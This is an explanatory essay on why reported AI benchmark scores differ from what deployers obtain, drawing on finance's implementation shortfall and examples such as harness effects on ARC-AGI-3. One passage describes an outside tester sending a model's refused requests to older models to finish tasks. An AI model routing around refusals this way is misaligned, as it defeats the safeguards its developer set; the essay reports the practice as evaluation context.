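# Reported AI Scores and What Deployers Can Obtain

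## How an AI score is produced and what a deployer gets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators test AI models, and a score is usually the share of those tasks that a model completes correctly. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent testing groups publish their own. Companies consult scores when choosing what to buy, and governments and developers consult them when judging whether a model could do serious harm. Every score comes from running a model under particular conditions, which often differ from the conditions under which people later use it.

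A hypothetical firm buys access to a coding model because the developer reports a score of 74% on a benchmark of 200 software bugs. When the firm's engineers run the same 200 tasks, the model fixes 58% of them. Both results are honest, but the setups differed. The developer tested a version without the filters later added for the public, gave it two pages of standing instructions, and set it to reason for as long as possible. The developer also ran the model inside its own software, which could search the code and run tests. For each bug, the model produced several candidate fixes, a selection program picked one, and hidden tests marked it right or wrong. The developer then averaged the marks over all the bugs and five repeats. The engineers used the public version through an editor plug-in, wrote two lines of instructions, kept the default settings, and took the first fix the model produced.

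The firm is a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses a released model for its own work or builds a product on it. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions on. A configuration is one complete choice of model version, harness, prompt, settings and sampling budget. The sampling budget is the tokens (fragments of words that models read and write), attempts, time or money allowed for each task. The reported score, 74%, is the published result under the evaluator's configuration, and the obtained score, 58%, is what the deployer gets under its own. The shortfall is the reported score minus the obtained score, here 16 points, and is negative when the deployer does better.

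Elicitation is anything people do to draw performance out of a trained model, including using prompts, tools and repeated attempts. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats elicitation experiments as a step in designing an automated test, so someone may have tried several configurations on the model before a score is reported.

### From the model to the score

A company can release one trained model in several versions. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic's own evaluators can test either version, but a deployer gets only the one Anthropic will sell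 it, and can at most decide what happens after a refusal. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an outside test, Vals AI sent refused requests to two older Claude models. With this help, Fable scored 85.02% on an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench, and 79.03% when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that precede each task, and its effect on scores varies a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, tried different prompts and sampling settings with one open model on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test is too short to distinguish that spread from chance. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a 2026 conference paper that reproduces four benchmarks, reports that prompt design shifted scores by 5 to 9 percentage points,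 with opposite effects on different types of task. A deployer that builds on a developer's programming interface writes its own system prompt, while a finished chat product uses the vendor's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of a September 2026 model, includes a warning that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the tested model's for this reason.

The harness usually matters more on tasks that take many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI reported that switching harness changed scores by up to 11% for the model GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Tools can have an even larger effect. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, o4-mini's score on a materials-science benchmark falls from 74% to 38% when it has no tools. Deployers can buy, download or write a harness, but the evaluator's may not be available to them. For example, Google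 used "an internal version" of its Antigravity harness for one of Gemini 3.5 Flash's coding scores, according to its *Model Evaluation* (2026) for that model.

Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model generates before it answers. Anthropic uses the highest setting as its standard, while OpenAI publishes the best result at any setting. Deployers choose the setting themselves and pay for what they use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured Fable 5.1 on its own benchmark at 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort, where a task cost $3.53. But on FrontierCode, which tests whether maintainers could merge a model's code as it stands, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6%. A deployer that raised the effort to try to match the reported score would have paid more for a lower one. At higher settings, the model made more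 small, unrequested edits in files outside the task, which the grader counts as failures.

Evaluators then decide how many times the model may try each task. The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on one attempt. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and all-k success is the share solved on every one of k attempts. The choice of measure can change the score considerably. On SRE-Bench, a test of reconstructing how a program works without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one agent test with a stricter rule, which gives credit only for success on all five runs.

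A deployer can buy as many attempts as it likes, but then it has to pick an answer. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, needs no outside help, but anything better needs a verifier: a test, program or person that can tell which of several answers is correct. Evaluators always have one, because a benchmark comes with an answer key or a set of tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), tested models with and without feedback on correctness, allowing up to 999 answers in a run. In the first condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the second, it was told whether the answer was right, and the run stopped at the first correct one. A firm with a good test suite is close to the second condition, while a firm that wants a market analysis is in the first.

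The evaluator controls almost all of the grading. When a model does the grading, the choice of model can affect the scores. On DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, Anthropic cites evidence that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Graders also sometimes reject correct work. When Anthropic's staff read Fable 5.1's failures on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, they found sound solutions that failed because the hidden tests were written around a single reference answer. The deployer has no say in the grading and applies its own standard, such as whether a senior engineer would accept the change.

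Last, the evaluator chooses which tasks count and averages the results over tasks and repeated runs. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench because even the original programs failed too many of the tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure. The average also doesn't show how success varies across tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, but a given model solves about two-thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A deployer's success rate will therefore be far above 52.6% or close to zero if its work resembles the tasks the model usually solves or those it usually fails, respectively.

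### Why the obtained score differs

Two parties that use nearly the same configuration can get nearly the same score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%. The public leaderboard, which used the same harness, lists them at 51.8% and 44.5%. A deployer that got the leaderboard's scores would have fallen 0.5 points short of Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 and exceeded its figure for Fable 5 by 2.5 points, both within the noise of the test. A shortfall of 16 points, like the invented firm's, therefore needs an explanation, and whether the firm can do anything about it depends on the cause.

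A deployer cannot recreate some test conditions, however much it spends. It cannot install a harness that exists only inside Google, and it cannot use Mythos 5.1 without passing the vetting. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* is based on tests of a public model, the only version the testers had. Google describes that model as a "variation" of the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A deployer also has no answer key for a problem that nobody has solved yet.

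Other conditions are available to anyone willing to pay for them. McFadyen and colleagues gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens a run on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual allowances. OpenAI charges $10 for a million input tokens to GPT-6 Astra and $50 for a million output tokens, with separate rates for text stored from earlier calls. At the plain input rate, a run of 10 million tokens would cost $100, and one such run for each of the invented firm's 200 bugs would cost $20,000. A price of $100 might be cheap for a flaw in a payment system, but it is absurd for a misaligned button. A firm that declines to spend the money has made a sensible decision, even though its obtained score is lower as a result.

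Deployers could easily recreate some conditions if they knew what they were. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling used. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked at a Google demonstration in which AI agents built an operating system from what the company called a single prompt. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write. A deployer may also not know how its own requests are handled. Epoch AI found that when it sent requests for one open model to Amazon's servers through an intermediary, the effort setting was lost on the way, and all three levels performed alike. A customer using that route could have kept changing the setting without learning why it had no effect.

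This last kind of gap is the easiest to close, though disclosure is uneven. OpenAI published the extra instructions it gave GPT-6 Astra for FrontierCode, and any deployer can copy them. Artificial Analysis lists the repeats, the grading method and the scoring rule for each of its tests. But when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, it said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible testing were "only beginning to emerge."

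### Two readers of one number

The firm in the example reads a score as a buyer who wants to know what to expect in ordinary use, with its own tools and budget. A risk assessor, perhaps in a government institute or on a developer's safety team, reads the same score to find out the most that anyone could obtain from the model. The assessor has to consider a determined attacker, who will pick the best harness available, spend freely and perhaps need to succeed only once. Anthropic allows for both readers by testing Mythos 5.1 when it wants to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 when it wants to measure what general users experience.

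Let S(c) be the average score a model would reach under configuration c. The evaluator uses configuration e and publishes S(e), while the buyer uses configuration d and will get S(d). The buyer's shortfall, S(e) − S(d), may be positive or negative. The assessor wants the largest value of S(c) over all the configurations anyone could put together, which cannot be below S(e) because e is one of them. Leaving aside noise and faulty grading, a published score can therefore be too low for the assessor but not too high, whereas it can be wrong in either direction for the buyer. Suppose a well-funded team could get 85% out of the invented firm's model. The reported 74% is then 16 points too high for the firm and 11 points too low for the assessor, so moving it closer to the right figure for one would make it less accurate for the other.

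A score from one configuration is weak evidence even for an assessor, and this problem may be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss more of what each new generation can do. They also point out that assessors need scores at small budgets, because these indicate what people with few resources could do.

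A ranking made with a common configuration may not show a buyer which model is best in its own harness. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), changing only the harness can substantially alter which models appear to perform best on some benchmarks. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading commercial products for finding out what the frontier can do. But a buyer that already has a harness should treat each model and that harness as one system and compare those systems.

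Apart from the conditions of measurement, a score can mislead a buyer because the benchmark tests the wrong skill. If the invented firm's model fixes 58% of the public bugs but only 45% of the firm's own under the same configuration, the further 13-point drop comes from the tasks and is not part of the shortfall. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider difference between performance in pre-release tests and in the world, which includes both the shortfall and the drop due to the tasks. The two are hard to separate in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but that result alone does not show how much a better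 configuration would have helped.

Investors faced the same problem earlier, because they have long had to judge strategies by paper portfolios, which record trades at quoted prices that real buyers and sellers often cannot get. They also rely on backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed on past prices. Anyone who runs enough backtests can find one that looks excellent by luck.

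## Implementation shortfall in finance and its use for AI scores

*Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) describes a paper portfolio, an imaginary portfolio in which every purchase happens at the moment of decision, at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and with no transaction costs. Real investors pay commissions and taxes, and usually pay more than the midpoint when they buy and accept less when they sell. A large order also moves the price against them.

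Leinweber credits Jack Treynor with first suggesting, in 1981, that investors measure the cost of trading by comparing the two portfolios. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, also explained why that cost can be far larger than the commission. The person on the other side of a trade is not a random investor but one with a reason to trade, and may know something the buyer doesn't. Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave the difference the name that finance still uses. Hasbrouck (2015), in *Transaction costs*, states Perold's original definition as

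implementation shortfall = return on the paper portfolio − return on the real portfolio.

The best-known case is Value Line, an American investment newsletter. According to Leinweber, its paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year from 1979 to 1991, while a real Value Line fund that made the same trades returned 16.1%. At those rates, $1,000 grows over twelve years to about $16,300 on paper and $6,000 in the fund. The fund traded slightly after the newsletter came out, to avoid trading ahead of its subscribers. Leinweber attributes the whole gap to implementation, which is plausible, but the two annual averages aren't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of fees or other costs. The case is also famous because its gap was so large, which makes it a poor guide to the usual size.

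### One trade in full

Suppose an investor decides to buy 1,000 shares when the price is $50.00. By the time the order reaches the market, the price is $50.20. The broker buys 700 shares at an average of $50.40, and the investor never gets the other 300. The price ends at $51.00, and the fees come to $14.

On paper, the investor owns 1,000 shares that have each gained $1.00, a profit of $1,000. In reality, 700 shares have each gained $0.60, which makes $420, or $406 after fees. The shortfall is $594, and it breaks down as follows:

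| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the order arrived | 700 × ($50.20 − $50.00) | $140 |
| Trading cost | 700 × ($50.40 − $50.20) | $140 |
| Missed shares | 300 × ($51.00 − $50.00) | $300 |
| Fees | | $14 |
| Total | | $594 |

About half of the loss comes from shares the investor never bought, and that half wouldn't appear on any broker's bill. Hasbrouck illustrates how easily people overlook this cost. A fund sends 100 orders to buy immediately at the market price, and 100 limit orders, which buy only at a set price or better. If the best buying and selling prices are $0.10 apart, the immediate orders cost $0.05 a share more than the midpoint, while the limit orders that succeed cost $0.05 less. The limit orders look better only if the fund ignores those that failed. They failed because the price rose, so the fund missed shares it would have profited from.

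The split among the four costs is partly a matter of convention. An accountant could charge the delay to all 1,000 shares, which would raise the delay cost to $200 and cut the cost of the missed shares to $240. *Implementation Shortfall in Transaction Cost Analysis* (Bhuyan, Singh and Khandoker, 2017) compared several ways of classifying the costs and found that they all produce the same total.

The choice of starting price matters more. Hasbrouck (2018), in *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, imagines a hedge fund manager who tells a trader one morning to buy Microsoft shares and a few days later to sell them, letting the trader choose the time of day for each trade. The fund makes $0.31 a share. If the benchmark for each trade is the previous day's closing price, the manager's decisions lose $0.05 a share and the trader's timing earns $0.36. If the benchmark is the same day's opening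 price, the manager's decisions lose $0.70 and the trader's timing earns $1.01.

A large shortfall doesn't prove that the trader did a bad job, either. In *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (2004), Hu measured the cost of large institutions' trades against the previous day's close. Market movements explained 90.4% of the variation in that cost. The trader's price relative to the average price over the trading period, a better measure of skill, explained only 5.7% when Hu tested it separately.

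### Paper and real returns across many funds

Later researchers looked for the same gap in whole investment styles. They sort shares by traits called factors, such as the size of the company or how cheap its shares are relative to its accounts (value). The momentum factor's return comes from buying recent winners and short-selling recent losers, which means borrowing and selling shares in the hope of buying them back for less. These returns look impressive on paper, but they exclude the cost of trading and borrowing hundreds of shares, many of them in small companies.

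Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, studied 4,267 American mutual funds between 1970 and 2016. They had no record of individual trades, so they worked from monthly returns. They first estimated how closely each fund's returns followed each factor, and then how much extra return the funds earned for each unit of that exposure. They did the same for paper portfolios of shares and subtracted the funds' result from the paper one. Momentum earned almost 9% a year on paper but about 1.5% in the funds, and their full-sample estimates of the gap ranged from 7.2% to 7.6% a year. In the second half of the period, from 1993, the gap was about 4.3% to 5.0% in their main comparison. They attribute roughly half of the momentum gap to the funds' inability to sell short.

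Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return (Unabridged)* (2017), by Arnott, Kalesnik and Wu, reports a similar exercise on 5,323 American funds. Its fund returns are mostly net of expenses, whereas Patton and Weller added the expenses back. It also compares the funds directly with the published factor returns, while Patton and Weller estimated the paper returns from share portfolios, using the same method as for the funds.

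| Factor | Gap in Patton and Weller, 1970–2016 (points a year) | Gap in Research Affiliates, 1991–2016 (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 7.2 to 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Value | 2.6 to 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Market as a whole | about 0 | 4.2 |
| Company size | about 0 | −0.7 |

Both teams found that momentum mostly disappeared in real funds and that the size factor survived. In the Research Affiliates study, the 1.4-point gap for value and the 0.7-point surplus for size could both be chance. The study's large gap for the market depends on the benchmark. It first compared funds with the return on shares minus the return on cash. When it instead used the difference in return between shares that swing widely with the market and shares that don't, and estimated the funds' exposures from past data only, the gap became a surplus of 1.6 points.

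Neither study observed what a fund was trying to do, so a fund with its own strategy may be mistaken for a costly attempt at momentum. Patton and Weller checked for this by looking at funds whose returns were almost completely explained by the standard factors, and still found large gaps. They also regard their estimates as lower bounds, because the funds that can follow a factor cheaply are the most likely to do so.

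Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025), in *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, built versions of five factors from large mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that an investor could buy, so they did not have to guess at fund managers' intentions. These versions lagged the paper factors by 2% to 4% a year. Trading costs and the fees for borrowing shares accounted for 58% of the difference. Johansson et al. interpret the rest as the cost of not holding exactly the paper portfolio, but they calculated it by subtraction, so it also includes any error in their estimates of the other costs.

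*Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018) used records of $1.7 trillion of real trades by one large manager over 19 years and found trading costs about a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested. Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown* identifies the manager as AQR Capital, which invests in such strategies and employs all three researchers. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer, but the data are unusually good. An earlier draft, *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (2012), explains that the researchers could see each trade the manager intended as well as the one it made, so they could measure the shortfall directly.

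Frazzini and colleagues measured what a skilled trader pays to buy and sell, while Patton and Weller's gap also includes the effects of the ban on short-selling and the funds' departures from the strategy. Patton and Weller also found that the return to momentum differed between small and large funds. The two papers' results can both be right if the shortfall depends on who is trading. An AI score likewise has a separate shortfall for each deployer.

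### From the reported score to the deployer's

Some finance studies already deduct several kinds of loss from one headline figure. In *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2020) started with the paper returns of 120 strategies and accounted for trading costs, modern trading technology and the decline in returns after publication. After these adjustments, the average strategy returned 0.08% a month.

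An AI score can be broken down in a similar way. The sum below is an adaptation made here, not a formula from a testing standard. As before, S(c) is the model's average score under configuration c, with e for the evaluator's and d for the deployer's. R is the score that the evaluator actually publishes. Two configurations lie in between. Configuration v is the evaluator's, but with the model version and servers that the deployer gets. Configuration h also has the deployer's harness and prompt. Switching to the deployer's effort setting and sampling budget then turns h into d, so

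R − S(d) = [R − S(e)] + [S(e) − S(v)] + [S(v) − S(h)] + [S(h) − S(d)].

The middle terms cancel, so the sum holds for any values. The four brackets are selection inflation, model version and serving, harness, and sampling budget. Selection inflation is the part of a best score that comes from luck when the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy results. If the evaluator made no such choice, the first bracket contains only ordinary noise. When the deployer uses the model for its own work, there is also a remainder for the difference in tasks.

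For the hypothetical firm from earlier, the steps might look like this (the intermediate scores are invented too):

| Change | Score after it | Points lost | Nearest cost in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the published result | 74% | | |
| Evaluator's average, without the lucky pick | 72% | 2 | None in Perold's definition |
| Public model version and servers | 69% | 3 | Delay, or a ban on short-selling |
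| Firm's harness and prompt | 62% | 7 | Trading cost |
| Default effort and first answer | 58% | 4 | Missed shares |
| Firm's own bugs | 45% | 13 | None in Perold's definition |

The harness has the closest parallel in finance. Investors can get different prices for the same order from different brokers, just as deployers can get different scores from the same model in different harnesses, and both can do something about it. Leinweber analysed 13,651 share purchases by a large pension fund and found that skilful, patient trading reduced costs. Small orders, which everyone expected to be cheap, accounted for a disproportionate share of the total cost, while large and difficult orders cost less than expected. Deployers might find something similar if they put all their engineering effort into the hardest tasks and run routine ones through a careless setup, though nobody can infer that from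 share trading.

Limiting the sampling budget is like leaving part of a share order unfilled. An investor who refuses to pay more than a set price misses some shares, and a firm that stops after one attempt loses the bug fixes that a second would have produced. Either decision may be right. But a test can also assume information that no user could have. Hasbrouck describes a backtest that uses each day's closing prices to buy at $22 and sell at $24, for a profit of $2.00. Traders don't know those prices until the closing auction is over. In the real market, the same rule buys at $22.10 and sells at $23.80, for a profit of $1.70. An AI test that uses the answer key to stop at the first correct answer makes the same kind of assumption, unless the deployer has its own verifier.

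When the tested model version differs from the one a deployer can obtain, the financial parallel depends on why they differ. If the provider has changed the model since the test, the loss resembles one caused by a delay between a decision and a trade. If the provider never sold the tested version, the loss resembles one caused by the ban on short-selling that applies to many mutual funds. In *Implementation Efficiency*, Grinold (2005) counts losses from such constraints together with transaction costs, and measures both against an ideal portfolio that has neither. The distinction still matters to a deployer, which can pay a cost but can't remove a constraint by paying more.

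Perold's definition does not include selection inflation or the change of tasks, because his paper portfolio starts from a decision that an investor has actually made, and the real portfolio aims to hold the same shares. Selection inflation is the same kind of problem as a lucky backtest. The change of tasks is closer to another weakness of backtests that Hasbrouck mentions, that the future market may not be like the past one.

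The firm can't fill in the whole table by itself. It can estimate the 62% by paying for the evaluator's effort setting and number of attempts in its own harness, if the developer disclosed them and the firm can reproduce how the final answer was chosen. That would separate the 4 points due to the budget from the other 12. The 72% and the 69% require the developer's harness, so only the developer can supply them. As with the delay and the missed shares, the size of a step can depend on the order in which the tester makes the changes.

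### Limits of the comparison

In the worked trade, every loss was in dollars, so a $14 fee and a $300 missed gain could be added. Benchmark points don't have a fixed value, since one point on the firm's test is two bugs, whether trivial or serious. Points from different benchmarks also can't be added. For example, adding the 5.1 points between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the 5.4 points between Cursor's two results for Fable 5.1 doesn't give any deployer's shortfall on any test.

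The starting points also differ, because an investor can look up the price at the moment of decision, while a tester has to estimate a model's average score. If the firm runs its 200 bugs once and fixes 58%, the standard error from chance differences between runs could be as high as 3.5 points. For the developer's average of 74% over five runs, it could be at most 1.4 points. A 16-point shortfall is too large to be this kind of noise, but the 3-point version step could easily be. Comparing two configurations with one run each gives a standard error of up to 4.9 points, and the firm might need about 25 runs of each to reduce it to 1 point.

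Finance has this problem too. Leinweber points out that the true cost of a trade is the difference between the price paid and the price that would have prevailed without the trade, and nobody can observe the second price. He argues that investors can still reduce this cost even though they can only measure it roughly. The fund studies are also statistical estimates, with wide margins of error. Finance's advantage is greatest for a single trade, where the paper profit can be calculated with arithmetic.

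A shortfall can be negative in both fields. Hasbrouck's trader bought Microsoft shares for $0.26 less than the benchmark and sold them for $0.10 more, so both shortfalls were negative, and some of the pension fund's trades in Leinweber's data also made a profit. But negative values mean something different in AI. A paper portfolio trades for free, so an investor who beats it has usually benefited from a price movement or from waiting for a better offer. The published AI score comes from one configuration, which may not be a good one for the task, so a deployer with a better harness can beat it every time without relying on luck. AI's closest equivalent to Grinold's ideal is the highest score that any configuration could reach, which no test measures directly.

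The biggest difference is that a large buyer drives up the price of the shares it still has to buy, so its shortfall grows with its size. In their 2012 draft, Frazzini and colleagues estimated that trading costs would consume the whole profit of the standard momentum strategy in American shares once a fund put about $52 billion into it. Querying an AI model doesn't change its weights (the numbers set by training), so the firm uses the same model for its thousandth bug as for its first unless the provider changes something. The deployer also has no counterparty, like the one Treynor described, who gains from its loss. It can therefore measure its shortfall on a small sample and expect it to hold for a large volume of similar work, which a fund manager can't safely do. Wider use of a model can still change what an advantage is worth, however.

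### Stating a score with its cost

Investment funds can quote returns after fees because both are amounts of money. AI developers could do something similar by publishing the average cost per task next to each score, ideally for a cheap configuration as well as an expensive one. Cursor's result for Fable 5.1 at medium effort, quoted earlier, already includes the cost per task. This cost should cover every attempt and any model that chooses between the answers, since a deployer would pay for those too.

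A buyer can turn such a pair into a single figure by deciding what a success is worth. If a solved task is worth v dollars, the configuration solves a share p of the tasks, and each attempt costs c dollars, the average net value per task is pv − c. Suppose the hypothetical firm could buy the evaluator's configuration for $12 per bug attempted, while its own costs $1. If a fixed bug is worth $40, the evaluator's configuration yields 0.74 × $40 − $12 = $17.60 per attempt, and the firm's own yields 0.58 × $40 − $1 = $22.20. The firm is better off with its own configuration, even though it scores 16 points lower. The evaluator's configuration becomes the better choice only when a fixed bug is worth more than $68.75, which is the $11 difference in cost divided by the 0.16 difference in the share of bugs fixed.

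That calculation leaves out the cost of failed fixes, which engineers have to find and discard. If each failed fix costs w dollars, the net value becomes pv − (1 − p)w − c, and the break-even point comes when v + w = $68.75. If each failed fix takes $30 of an engineer's time, the evaluator's configuration is worth buying for any bug worth more than $38.75.

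## The harness around the model

In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without changing the model. The benchmark consists of small two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, rules and goal by experiment. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human testers needed, so a model can finish every game and still lose points for taking too many actions.

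OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two harnesses. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's, where it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send it everything it needs at each step. Sol reasons privately before it chooses an action. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only the past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In a long game, those could include the moves that had revealed the rules.

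OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary the model continues from. With this harness, Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested. It also published a score only for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each. But the explanation makes sense, and ARC Prize's later tests support it.

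Compaction has drawbacks too, since a summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI has since added an option to Codex, its coding product, that lets the newer GPT-6 Astra keep running notes and search the older text. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes a prize-winning method by Alexis Fox and co-authors that lets a model use code to search the complete record of what it saw and did. Even plain deletion can work. The Duck, an early prize-winner in ARC Prize's own competition, drops its oldest messages so that it can keep playing indefinitely.

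### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when OpenAI released the model in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the features that the model's own developer designed for managing long histories, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the Semi-Private games, which the public can't download:

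| Effort setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best adapter run scored 37.2 points higher than the best Standard run and cost $7,281 less. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Higher effort also usually made runs cheaper, probably because a model that thinks less makes more moves before it finishes or gives up.

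ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences among the scores in the adapter column, which range from 96.7% to 99.9%, may be mostly chance. The gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points at every effort setting, which is far too consistent to be chance.

Astra adapted to the Standard harness by taking good notes. It developed an algebra-like shorthand for the games, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan to move two coloured mechanisms. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model records the information it will need once it no longer has access to anything else.

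The gap persisted in the next version. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in mid-November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. According to Faisal, it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard harness and the adapter because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

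ARC Prize's original objection to custom harnesses was that they can contain human solutions to the task. The Decoder, a news site, reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude harnesses with built-in strategies for particular games, but a weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it tests them in an unfamiliar situation.

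Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is a more serious problem. OpenAI did this on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the comparison and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated it. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

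TNW's comparison is right, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol had both settings in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, although that test used the public games. Astra scored much higher in the Standard harness, without either setting. The near-perfect score required both the new model and the adapter.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score in Faisal's report, at 81.2%. That is almost 19 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in the other harness, but 10.9 points above Astra's Standard score.

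### Which score a deployer obtains

Deployers who build on the Responses API, OpenAI's current programming interface, can turn on both settings, and Codex and ChatGPT users already have them. The adapter score is more realistic for these customers. If they took 62.7% as the reported score and could get 99.9% on similar games, their shortfall would be −37.2 points, and a test designed to be neutral between companies would have understated what they could get.

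Other deployers work in conditions closer to the Standard harness. A firm that wants to switch freely between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models may write one harness for all of them that passes on only the visible text and the results of actions. A simple harness like this may discard Astra's hidden reasoning because another company's model can't use it. A firm that still uses OpenAI's older interface can also lose the reasoning. Without it, a firm could score about 37 points below the published 99.9% on these games.

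The firm would also pay more for the lower score, whereas the deliberate economies described earlier, such as taking the first answer instead of paying for several, save money. A firm can still have good reason to accept the loss, such as being able to change suppliers. The loss should be small for single questions, because there is no earlier reasoning to discard. It matters most for an agent that has to learn from dozens of its own steps.

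A firm's own work probably doesn't consist of puzzle games, so these results give it no reason to expect 99.9% or 62.7% on that work. The launch page that listed Astra at 99.9% and Opus 5 at 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 also listed them at 67.0 and 68.1 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The two results don't conflict, because the tests measure different skills. But a buyer who used the ARC-AGI-3 scores to choose a coding agent would have seen a huge difference between two models that scored almost the same on the coding index.

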